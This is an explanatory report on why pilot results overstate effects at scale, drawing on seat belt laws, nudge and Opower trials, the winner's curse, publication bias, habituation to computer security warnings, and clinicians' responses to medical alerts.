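Seat belt laws provide a test of Evans's formula, which allows for selective recruitment. When US states passed these laws, belt use typically rose from about 16 to 45 percent. The simple calculation predicts 12.7 percent fewer deaths among the people covered, and Evans's formula predicts 9.7 percent. Four national estimates found reductions of between 6 and 9 percent, so allowing for selective recruitment removes about half of the error or more. The British law of 1983 raised use from about 40 to 90 percent and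 so reached many of the reluctant drivers. Here the allowance raises the forecast slightly, from about 25 to 26 percent, which moves it further from the estimated falls of 20 and 23 percent.

Evans attributes the remaining shortfall to night driving, when fewer drivers wear belts and no one counted belt use. Reducing all the observed use rates by a fifth overcorrected, while reducing them by a tenth gave a close fit. Because he tried both, the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) found no significant support for another possible explanation, that drivers take more risks once belted. It also found that belt use prevented fewer deaths than NHTSA's figure implied, as selective recruitment predicts while some drivers still don't wear belts.

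The riskiest people respond least to safety laws in some groups but not in others. In surveys of American adults from 1985 to 1993, seatbelt laws changed the habits of men, young people and drinkers less than those of others. Carpenter and Stehr (2007), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Laws on Seatbelt Use, Motor Vehicle Fatalities*, accept that pattern for adults but found the reverse among high-school students between 1991 and 2005, with the largest effects on those who drank or who drove after drinking. The students were reporting their own belt use as passengers, and a new law may encourage them to overstate it. But traffic deaths among young people also fell by about 8 percent where police could stop a car for an unfastened belt alone, so students probably did wear belts more.

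### When the people left over respond less

Seat belts do more for late adopters, who crash more, but a reminder may do less for the people it reaches late, because anyone who only needed reminding has already acted. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect among later recipients in two trials of text messages about COVID-19 vaccination at UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider. In the first trial, with 187,134 patients, a reminder raised vaccinations at the provider within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points. In the second, which enrolled patients who had neither booked nor received a dose about a week later, a reminder raised vaccinations by 0.8 points.

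Habituation could explain part of that drop, since many of these patients had already received one message. The first trial offers a cleaner comparison because nobody in it had yet received a reminder from the study. Its reminder had a larger effect on patients who had recently had a flu shot, and little or no effect in Republican-leaning counties, where people were on average less keen on the vaccine. Patients enrolled in batches, and the reminder also had less effect in batches where few people got vaccinated without one.

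Across 123 nudge trials, Saccardo and colleagues found that effects grew as take-up without a nudge rose from almost nothing to about 30 percent, then shrank as it rose further. A nudge cannot increase take-up among people who would act anyway. A pilot among moderately willing people can therefore overstate the effect on people who are reluctant or very keen.

If a pilot's volunteers were unusual, forecasters also need to know how much risk the remaining people carry and how readily they respond. These two factors may have opposite effects on the result. For example, a warning about dangerous software might last reach careless users, who have the most to gain from heeding it but may be the least likely to do so.

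### Which organisations go first

Who takes part also depends on which organisations agree to host trials. The American company Opower mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Allcott analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Some utilities hosted several trials, usually because they began with one group of customers and added others later.

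In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by 1.7 percent. At the next 101 sites, the average cut was 1.26 percent after adjustment for how often the letters came, about a quarter less. Allcott tried to predict the later result from detailed data on half a million households at the early sites, but his two methods gave about 1.7 and 1.9 percent.

The second forecast was less accurate than making no adjustment. At later sites, 36 percent of homes had electric heating, compared with 12 percent at early ones, and in the early trials such homes had saved about one percentage point more than others. The adjustment therefore raised the predicted savings, but a factor it left out was reducing the actual savings. Applied to the whole country, the two forecasts would overstate first-year electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million.

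Three mechanisms account for part of the difference:

- **Heavy users first.** Many utilities began with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut. Within a utility, each new trial did 0.09 points worse on average than the one before, and much of that decline disappears once the customers' electricity use is taken into account.
- **Willing communities.** Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were quicker to sign up, and their customers also responded more.
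- **Ownership.** For-profit utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers then saved less, perhaps because they pay less attention to what the company sends them.

Only the choice of heavy users was a deliberate attempt to start where the effect would be largest. According to Allcott, Opower and its first partners had little idea how results would vary between utilities. Starting with responsive customers is sensible when money is short, but it is a mistake to treat their results as typical.

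Later trials found smaller effects. The academic experiment that inspired Opower's letters used door-hangers at about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and its effects were three to six times those of Opower's first ten trials. The 46 Opower sites that started after January 2012 averaged savings of 1.05 percent. Households getting used to the letters cannot explain the decline, because every Opower figure covers a site's own first year, so the later households had not been reading them for longer. A fading novelty effect is harder to rule out, though most households had probably never heard of the letters before one arrived.

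Measured characteristics of the utilities explain just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites. The rest may reflect unrecorded differences or something that changed over time, such as more efficient appliances. Even with 111 trials, the effect of a national programme remained uncertain. Applying the trials' average effect to every large US utility gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, while correcting for known differences between utilities gives $1.45 billion.

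Allcott also describes two large trials from the 1990s that tested surgery for hardened arteries in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some of their patients.

Running more trials does not fix this problem if sites keep volunteering. A few sites chosen at random can give a more accurate estimate. Savings at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten random sites would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.14 points. The average of the first ten actual sites differed by about 0.4 points. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method for evaluators who can choose their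 sites. The evaluator specifies in advance the difference that seems most threatening, such as later sites being poorer, and chooses sites that limit the worst error a shift in that direction could cause.

### Why the best of several pilots disappoints

A pilot can overstate an effect even when its participants and sites are typical. Suppose a company tests ten designs of a warning. Unknown to the company, every design reduces the share of users who make a dangerous mistake from 20 to 15 percent. Each pilot has 320 users with the warning and 320 without. The estimated reduction then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an estimate of 2 or 8 points would not be unusual when the true reduction is 5.

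The company launches the design with the best result. On average, the highest of ten such estimates lies 1.54 standard errors above the truth:

5 + 1.54 × 3 = 9.6 points

After launch, the warning reduces mistakes by 5 points, about half the effect estimated in the pilot. The true effect was also 5 points during the pilot, but the pilot overestimated it. Statisticians call this overestimation of a winning result the *winner's curse*. Four times as many users in each pilot would halve the standard error and lower the expected winning estimate to 7.3 points.

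Running the winning pilot again with new users of the same kind would show whether luck had inflated its result. If the result falls to 5 straight away, it had. If it stays near 10 and the launch still disappoints, there must be another cause, perhaps the people reached at scale or their repeated exposure to the warning.

Real designs usually differ in their true effects, so picking the winner does some good. If true effects vary around 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise stays the same, the winning design has an average true effect of 8.3 points and an average estimate of 11.5. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two errors that people often confuse. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and its true effect, which is 3.3 points in this example. The second is the gap between that estimate and the true effect of the best design, which is smaller, about 1.9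 points, because the winner is not always the best. Anyone forecasting results after launch needs the first of these errors.

A standard remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, and to pull noisier estimates harder. In this example noise and real differences contribute equally to the spread of results, so the right correction is to move each estimate halfway towards 5, which turns 11.5 into 8.3. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) develops a more flexible version for companies that run many online experiments, in which the correction varies between experiments. Large-scale replication would also work, but the paper describes it as too expensive. When a whole country is about to adopt a safety measure, repeating the winning pilot once seems to cost little by comparison.

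### Published nudges and government trials

Academic publishing can select results in much the same way, by favouring statistically significant ones. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap in effect between nudges published in journals (8.7 percentage points) and those run by governments (1.4 points) to this kind of selection.

According to an earlier draft by DellaVigna and Linos, the median nudge went to 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a typical government trial.

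By the usual formula, an effect that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is 2.8 times the trial's standard error, so the standard error in a typical journal trial was about 2.25 points. To be statistically significant, an estimate must be about twice the standard error, or 4.4 points. A nudge that truly adds 1.4 points could therefore reach significance in such a trial only if chance at least tripled its apparent effect. A typical government trial could detect the same 1.4 points without help from chance.

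The journal results show signs of this filter. Papers whose strongest result just reached significance were more than four times as common as papers whose strongest result just missed it. The government trials showed no such jump. In the draft, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without significant results had about a one in ten chance of reaching a journal. Correcting for this lowered the journal average to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

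The government units tested different nudges from those in the journals. They relied mostly on letters and emails, while academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choice itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much effect any particular measure lost. One study also has a surprisingly large influence on the journal average, which drops to 6.4 points without it. That study reported that telling shoppers organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones raised the organic share from 25 to 76 percent. The research blog Data Colada pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned shoppers to the comparison group.

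Saccardo and colleagues dispute how much of the gap selective publication explains. In their 123 trials, which overlap with the earlier set, academic nudges did 5.7 points better than government ones. They argue that the willingness of the participants and the choice of outcome help to explain the difference, even after allowing for publication bias. Their vaccination trial shows how much the outcome can matter:

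| Vaccinations counted | Effect of the first reminder |
|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 1.0 points |
| Anywhere in California, within eight weeks | 0.05 points |

*Effect of one text reminder on COVID-19 vaccination, by what the researchers counted.*

Most of the extra patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would have had the vaccine anyway, somewhere else or a little later. The trial was large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the 2.8-point effect. The trial measured a narrower outcome than the one a health ministry would care about, so the drop to 0.05 comes from a difference in what was measured.

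Researchers who know the literature would struggle to correct for all this by intuition. Before the government results came out, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times too high. People who used nudges in their work guessed 1.95 points.

### How far to correct

Recent reviews also examine whether the average nudge has any effect. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 earlier reviews, with about 30 million participants, that found a small positive effect. After correction for publication bias, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

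Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of measures such as energy advice and recycling campaigns. The uncorrected average effect was 0.09 standard deviations in the desired direction. Larger studies found much smaller effects, with averages of 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in those with more. After a correction based on this pattern, the estimated probability that the average effect is exactly zero was 98 percent.

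That conclusion may be too strong. When Hardaker and colleagues used only models of selection by statistical significance, the evidence favoured neither zero nor a real effect. Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than selective publication, such as more personal methods or keener participants. In the same data, studies whose participants had selected themselves averaged 0.28, against 0.04 for the others. So some of the difference that the correction attributes to missing results may be a difference between volunteers and everyone else. A manager planning a general launch should expect the lower figure under either explanation, but the measure would still be worth offering to volunteers only if they respond differently from everyone else.

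Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to similar corrections of a well-known 2022 review. The review found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which two reanalyses cut to 0.01 and 0.04. The reanalyses assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetric bell curve. Published effects cluster just above zero with a long tail of large ones, so a symmetric curve fits only if a great many harmful nudges went unpublished. That may be the case, but it could equally be that most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, and the published data alone are not enough to determine which is true.

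The objection is sound, but Replication Index's alternative figure, 0.37, is an average of positive results only, and nobody planning a new measure knows beforehand that its result will be positive. The government trials are a better guide because their record is complete, so using them requires no assumption about missing studies. Their average effect was clearly above zero but far below the journals' figure. Opower's letters also had small, positive effects, with savings of 0.5 to 2.6 percent across all 111 sites.

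## Laboratory and field experiments on repeated computer warnings

Researchers study habituation by showing the same people the same signal many times. Computer warnings suit these experiments because software can record every display and click.

### How researchers observe habituation

Most early studies inferred habituation from what people did or said. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 earlier experiments, all confined to a single session. In one of them, 81 percent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 percent of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. These self-reports are weak evidence because people can habituate without noticing.

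Newer studies measure attention more directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is active. Visual areas usually respond less when someone sees a picture again. Eye trackers count fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot, and people make fewer of them on a familiar picture. Mouse movements are cheaper to measure, and people who pay less attention to a warning tend to move the cursor across it faster.

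*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports an fMRI study in which visual processing dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures.

People seem to habituate to warnings much as they do to other images. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people a set of security warnings and a set of ordinary program screenshots, six times each. Some brain areas responded more strongly to the warnings throughout, but in most areas the response to both kinds of image fell at a similar rate. General tiredness doesn't explain the decline, because other screenshots, shown only once during the session, nearly always drew a stronger response than the last showing of a repeated image.

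A person whose brain responds less to a familiar warning can still recognise it at a glance and do the safe thing, so a study of safety has to measure behaviour as well as brain response. The 2018 paper measures both, in two separate experiments.

### Five days in a scanner

Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 each lay in an fMRI scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) had already reported this experiment in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, so that paper and the later one count as one piece of evidence.

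Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Of these images, 160 were security warnings, made up of 40 different warnings shown four times each. Twenty of the warnings looked the same at every showing. The other 20 were *polymorphic*, meaning that their appearance changed from one showing to the next. They might carry a warning symbol, have a red background, jiggle or grow on the screen.

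On the first day, people made an average of 9.1 fixations on a warning. By the fifth day the average was 7.35, about 19% lower, and more than half of that drop came between the first and second days.

Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations on a warning each time it reappeared, so they made about 0.76 fewer on the fourth showing than on the first. By the first showing the next day, they had regained 0.37, or about half. The remaining loss of 0.39 a day adds up to about 1.6 fixations over four nights, close to the observed fall of 1.75.

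In the eye-tracking data, this recovery also appeared to shrink as the week went on, which would fit older laboratory work on habituation. The brain scans are less clear. They showed no significant recovery on the fifth day, but a direct test for shrinking recovery found nothing significant. With 15 people, that test could easily have missed a real change.

One theory of habituation is that the brain stores a model of each signal and responds less when the next one matches it. A warning that keeps changing should match less well, so people should habituate to it more slowly. Fixations on the polymorphic warnings fell about a third more slowly than fixations on the other warnings within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the week, but they recovered no better overnight.

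### Three weeks with an app store

For the second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students it had nothing to do with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three of ten little-known apps and rank them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions named four that students must never accept, including permission to delete their photos and to charge purchases to their credit card. Everyone had to pass a quiz on them before starting.

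Of the 134 students who began the study, 32 dropped out early. The remaining 102 saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings per weekday, and more than a third of these warnings contained a forbidden request. Adherence meant refusing an app that made such a request.

| Design of the warning | Students | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87 | 55 |
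| Polymorphic | 47 | 87 | 76 |

*Share of apps with forbidden permissions that students refused, in percent.*

Without the warning, students would not have known which apps to refuse, so the adherence rate roughly equals the warning's effect. On that assumption, after about 70 warnings per student, the exposure factor in the accounting formula was 0.63 for the fixed design and 0.87 for the polymorphic one.

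At the end, the students still knew which permissions mattered. They rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. After a break of a day or more, the odds that they refused a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high as without a break. Such recovery is typical of habituation, although the effect of the break is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

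The students may also have relaxed because nothing bad ever happened. The apps were safe, and the four forbidden permissions do not exist on real Android phones. Vance and colleagues point out that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet adherence fell much less with the polymorphic design. That is a good reason to think the lack of consequences did not cause the 21-point gap between the groups, but it does not explain why adherence also fell by 11 points in the polymorphic group. Habituation, the lack of consequences and boredom with a daily chore could all have contributed to that fall. Everyone in that group noticed that the design kept changing, so some may also have guessed what the researchers were testing.

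### Would variation keep working?

The three-week experiment was short compared with the years people spend using a phone or an operating system. The app store had 16 polymorphic designs and rotated through four at a time, with a new set every four days. At that rate the designs would have lasted 16 working days, and the experiment ended after 15, so students never saw a set return. In the scanner experiment, the same four variations kept returning and still slowed the decline, but only over five days.

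If adherence to the polymorphic warning kept falling by 11 points every three weeks, it would reach 55 percent in just under nine weeks. Extending the paper's own statistical model in the same way gives about seven and a half weeks. Either figure could be too low, because habituation often levels off, or too high, because designs would start to repeat. This evidence suggests that varying the design delays the decline in adherence, but it does not show that variation still helps after two years.

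A supplier could keep inventing new warning designs, but users may then find it harder to spot a fake warning because genuine ones would have no fixed appearance.

Showing fewer warnings may have a more lasting effect. Vance and colleagues recommended in 2017 that companies drop routine security alerts and keep polymorphic designs for important messages. They also suggested testing whether gaps of more than a day between warnings restore more attention. Someone who sees one permission warning a week would take about 16 months to see as many as these students saw in three weeks, and would have a week's rest before each one. Attention to rare warnings therefore probably falls more slowly than it did in the experiments.

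Anderson, Kirwan and Vance co-wrote every scanner study described here, and most of the participants were young people at a university. A sample of 15 can reveal a large average decline in attention, but it provides little information about how much people differ.

### Carry-over between similar notifications

Even a rare warning can seem familiar, because software companies encourage developers to give their messages a consistent look. Users also see many messages. In an analysis of about 40,000 Android users, phones displayed an average of 26 notifications a day. If habituation to one message carries over to others that resemble it, people may tune out a warning they have never seen before.

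Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 online participants, who sorted pictures of Batman, supposedly on live websites, into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant saw one imitation Firefox browser message. For some it appeared after the first picture, before any score box, and for others it appeared after 14 score boxes.

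| Browser message | Clicked through, no score boxes before | Clicked through, after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share your location | 25 | 46 |
| Install a browser extension | 25 | 39 |
| Open a file with macros | 13 | 8 |
| Save a program file | 3 | 3 |

*Share of people who took the risky option, in percent, calculated from the odds in the paper. Messages that looked most like the score box come first.*

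People clicked through the two look-alike messages more often after seeing the score boxes. The evidence is fairly strong for the location request and weaker for the extension, where the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. With about 60 people per cell, the results for the other two messages are also uncertain. So few people saved the program file that even a doubled or tripled risk would be hard to detect.

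Reaction times follow a similar pattern. After the score boxes, people responded about 1.1 seconds faster to the location request and 0.7 seconds faster to the extension request. The paper reports no change for the message about saving a program, but its figures show that people responded about half a second faster (*p* = 0.021). Carry-over may therefore weaken gradually as messages look less alike.

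As a check for tiredness, some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a browser message. They responded to it no faster after 14 score boxes than after none, nor did they move the mouse any faster.

A follow-up by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), also called *The Fog of Warnings*, adds two field experiments and an fMRI study. It again finds that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Making warnings look different from notifications and requiring a different kind of action to respond to them each reduce the carry-over. Carry-over can happen even when people consciously know the difference, so teaching them to tell the two apart may not be enough.

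Carry-over complicates the test for habituation described earlier, in which a colleague returns from long leave and sees the office sign for the first time. If the colleague spent those months in another building full of similar signs, a weak response could still be due to habituation. Similarly, a new user of one product may already have habituated to its warnings through other products.

Carry-over therefore also depends on what other companies do. A pilot of a new warning includes the habituation people already have from existing notifications, but not the habituation that will follow if other companies copy the design. Each company benefits from using a warning that stands out, but the warning stands out less as more companies imitate it. A company can partly protect its warnings by keeping its own routine messages plain, but it cannot control notifications from other apps on the phone.

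### Habituation, habit and learned distrust

The Batman experiment may have measured reflexive clicking by some participants as well as habituation, because they had already clicked "continue" 14 times in a box that looked much like the location request. The duck check rules out tiredness, but it doesn't rule out this reflex because the duck looked nothing like the score box. The 2019 paper itself notes that people might have learned where and when to click.

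The appendix to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* distinguishes habituation from habit. Habituation weakens attention to a signal and can occur without the person doing anything. A habit is a learned action that a cue triggers automatically, usually because the action has worked before. Someone who has habituated to a warning barely looks at it, whereas someone in the habit of dismissing it may look straight at it and still press the button before thinking.

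A new colour or symbol may restore attention, but users can still click the usual button out of habit. To break the habit, designers have to change the action. In an older laboratory study, users ignored warnings less often in risky situations when the option buttons appeared in random positions. The researchers credited reduced habituation, but the result fits a disrupted habit at least as well, since moving the buttons would also interfere with the usual click. Habit probably matters most for people who respond to similar dialogs all day, such as doctors dismissing medication alerts or programmers approving an AI agent's actions.

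People can also learn that a warning is usually false, so they notice and understand it but decide that checking isn't worth their time. That may be reasonable. If one warning in 500 precedes real trouble and each takes ten seconds to check, catching one real problem takes about 83 minutes. This is worthwhile if the problem is an emptied bank account but not if it is an unwanted toolbar. The remedy is to show the warning less often when nothing is wrong, since a more striking design would mainly waste more of people's time.

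Students using the app store had unusually good reasons to keep reading its warnings, because more than a third contained a forbidden request and students could lose course credit for accepting too many. In real settings where most warnings are false alarms, people could learn to distrust them and adhere even less, and changing the design would do little to prevent that.

Researchers can separate habituation, habit and distrust by changing one thing at a time. If changing a warning's appearance restores both eye fixations and safe choices, habituation was probably the cause. If people look at the warning but choose safely only when the buttons move, habit is more likely. If adherence rises only after people have found the warnings accurate for some time, they had learned to distrust them. The app store experiment varied only the warning's appearance, so it can't show how much of the remaining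 loss was due to habit or distrust.

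## Hospital records of responses to medical alerts

Doctors in many hospitals and clinics order drugs and tests through an electronic health record. The software checks each order against the patient's details and displays an alert if it detects a possible problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. Other alerts are reminders of care that is due, such as a flu vaccination. A doctor can usually accept an alert, for example by cancelling the order, or override it by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. The software logs these responses, so hospitals have years of records of how people react to warnings in their ordinary work. These logs don't show whether the doctor or the alert was right, whereas in the app store experiment the researchers had decided in advance which permissions students should refuse.

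### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Clinicians in earlier studies overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Such rates don't by themselves show alert fatigue, a sustained fall in appropriate responses among people who receive many alerts, although they are often cited as evidence of it. If 95 out of 100 alerts are irrelevant to the patient, an attentive doctor will override those 95.

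Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether each override was a mistake. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90 percent of drug interaction alerts, and that about 84 percent of those overrides appear appropriate. By these figures, doctors accept 10 of every 100 alerts, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. If all 10 acceptances were correct, doctors acted on about 40 percent of the alerts that deserved action, so the 10 percent acceptance rate greatly understates how well they responded.

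The share of appropriate overrides varies widely between types of alert. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, about 60 percent of all overrides were appropriate. The share was 98 percent for alerts about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2 percent for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. A low override rate doesn't mean that the overrides are appropriate. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, far less than for any other type studied there. Reviewers examined 21 of these overrides and judged 18 to be inappropriate.

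In the same Boston units, there were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the reviewers' judgements had some medical meaning, but the sixfold difference probably overstates the harm from ignoring an alert. In 52 of the 56 events, the drug was only a possible cause. Most events were abnormal heart readings, and the reviewers had considered patients' earlier heart readings when judging the overrides. Some patients in the "inappropriate" group may therefore have already been closer to an abnormal reading.

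Researchers who measure alert fatigue seldom account for whether responses to alerts are appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one defined alert fatigue in a way that researchers could apply to data, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That definition makes the claim that too many alerts cause fatigue circular. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences, but they have not yet tested this measure.

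### How responses to a single alert change

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The physicians received an alert when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial that was recruiting. Their response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent.

Later accounts disagree about the speed of the decline. The abstract gives a fall of 2.7 percent "for each advancing time period" without saying how long a period was. Ancker and colleagues describe it as 2.7 percent a week, whereas Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* describes it as 2.7 percent every two weeks. The two versions predict very different final rates:

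- **Weekly:** 50 × 0.973³⁶ = 18.7 percent
- **Every two weeks:** 50 × 0.973¹⁸ = 30.5 percent

The two-week version is much closer to the observed 35 percent. According to Health Data Management, responses also stabilised after the initial decline, which would explain most of the remaining gap. The 2.7 percent must be a relative fall, because 18 drops of 2.7 percentage points would have brought the rate close to zero.

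Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33 percent to 9 percent. In the accounting formula, the exposure factor would be 0.7 for responding to the alert and less than 0.3 for referring a patient. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients first, leaving fewer to refer later. The decline in responses is harder to explain this way, but it could be due to either habituation or a fading novelty effect. The alert was also a request to help with research, and physicians may keep responding for longer to an alert about a patient's safety.

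Ancker and colleagues looked for a similar decline in how often clinicians accepted reminders and didn't find one. They used records from 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York, covering 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts, which left little room for a decline.

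The study tested two explanations for alert fatigue, *desensitisation* (habituation) and *cognitive overload*, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort through. If desensitisation were the cause, a new reminder should get its best response in its first months. Of six new reminders with long enough records, only one had a response that peaked early and then dropped. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and more of them would have had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on, which could explain the drop. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

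These results are fairly weak evidence against desensitisation. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. If habituation carries over between similar messages, as it did in the experiments with browser notifications, clinicians would respond less even to a new reminder from the start. The response rate for Embi and Leonard's alert started at 50 percent, so it had more room to decline. Monthly averages could also hide a decline that ended after a few exposures.

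Another set of records shows doctors adjusting to a new alert within a few months. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) describes an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure at Duke University's clinics. The median doctor kept it open for 10 seconds in each of the first two months, and for 6 seconds from the third month onwards. Doctors may have stopped reading it carefully, or they may have learned where to find the number they needed. The logs record only how long the alert stayed open, so we can't tell which from them.

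Doctors may also override alerts out of habit, as *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes. If so, an override doesn't show that the doctor read the alert and found it irrelevant. At Duke, doctors closed 67 percent of alerts about inpatients in under three seconds, which fits this idea, but they could also have quickly recognized a familiar message.

### How other alerts affect the response

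Ancker and colleagues found more support for overload. Acceptance of reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

If each extra reminder really caused a 30 percent drop, adding reminders would eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept:

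| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.37 |

*Acceptances relative to a visit with one reminder, if each extra reminder lowers acceptance by 30 percent.*

A fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted, and the median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. The 95 percent bounds on the drop in acceptance with each added reminder run from 18 to 40 percent, so the total could peak anywhere from two to five reminders. The total also counts every reminder as equally valuable. If the first one concerns the most serious risk, adding a second makes the doctor 30 percent less likely to act on it, even though total acceptances rise.

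However, the 30 percent figure comes from comparing the averages of different clinicians, so it cannot establish that extra reminders caused the drop. Clinicians who receive many reminders may treat patients with more complicated needs, for whom the standard advice is less often suitable. Ignoring reminders could also increase the number a clinician receives per visit, because many of the ignored ones will probably reappear at the next visit.

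Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same data, clinicians were 91 percent more likely to accept a reminder with each additional drug alert per visit. The extra drug alerts seem unlikely to have made them more attentive, and Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients, such as the number of drugs they took. A similar difference could distort the 30 percent figure. A convincing test would randomly vary how many reminders the same clinician sees from visit to visit.

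A higher share of repeats could by itself account for up to two thirds of the 10 percent drop in acceptance, without any loss of attention to new reminders. If clinicians never accept a repeat and accept first-time reminders at a constant rate, a rise in the share of repeats from the median of 26 percent to 31 percent cuts the share of first-time reminders from 74 to 69 percent, and average acceptance falls by about 7 percent. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88 percent of its repeats, compared with 52 percent after accepting it. Many clinicians may already have made up their minds about the patient.

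Better evidence comes from tracking responses to one alert as the number of other alerts changed. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied 55,649 visits to 418 physicians at UCLA Health, where an alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. Physicians responded to 50 to 60 percent of these alerts for more than a year after the records began in September 2017. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in the same visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response to the depression alert then gradually declined. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic restrictions of March 2020.

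Physicians who had recently seen more alerts of any kind (apart from drug alerts, which the study left out) were generally less likely to respond:

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39 |
| 125 to 333 | 42 |
| 334 to 720 | 32 |
| More than 720 | 20 |

*Response rate in percent, adjusted for differences between physicians and patients.*

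The pattern barely changed when the analysis controlled for all lasting differences between physicians, which addresses the main weakness of the comparison by Ancker and colleagues. UCLA Health had no group of clinics that kept the old number of alerts, and the depression alert was getting older as the other alerts multiplied. But age alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, given the long stable period before the number of alerts rose.

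Alerts from the previous three months had a larger effect on responses than other alerts in the same visit. The adjusted response rate was 35 percent when the visit had no other alerts and 30 percent when it had three or more. The larger effect of earlier alerts looks more like habituation to alerts in general than momentary overload. The disagreement between the two explanations may therefore depend partly on what counts as repeating a signal, since a new reminder can appear in a familiar kind of box.

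Murad and colleagues counted a click on any option in the alert as a response, including the option stating that the patient was already in treatment. Psychiatrists responded least, at 8 percent, presumably because they didn't need a prompt to consider depression. The study did not show that patients received worse care.

The same problem affects messages outside the patient record. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* reports that each additional message per week lowered a health worker's odds of remembering a particular message by 41 percent, with wide bounds of 13 to 61 percent.

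### Why a successful pilot can mislead

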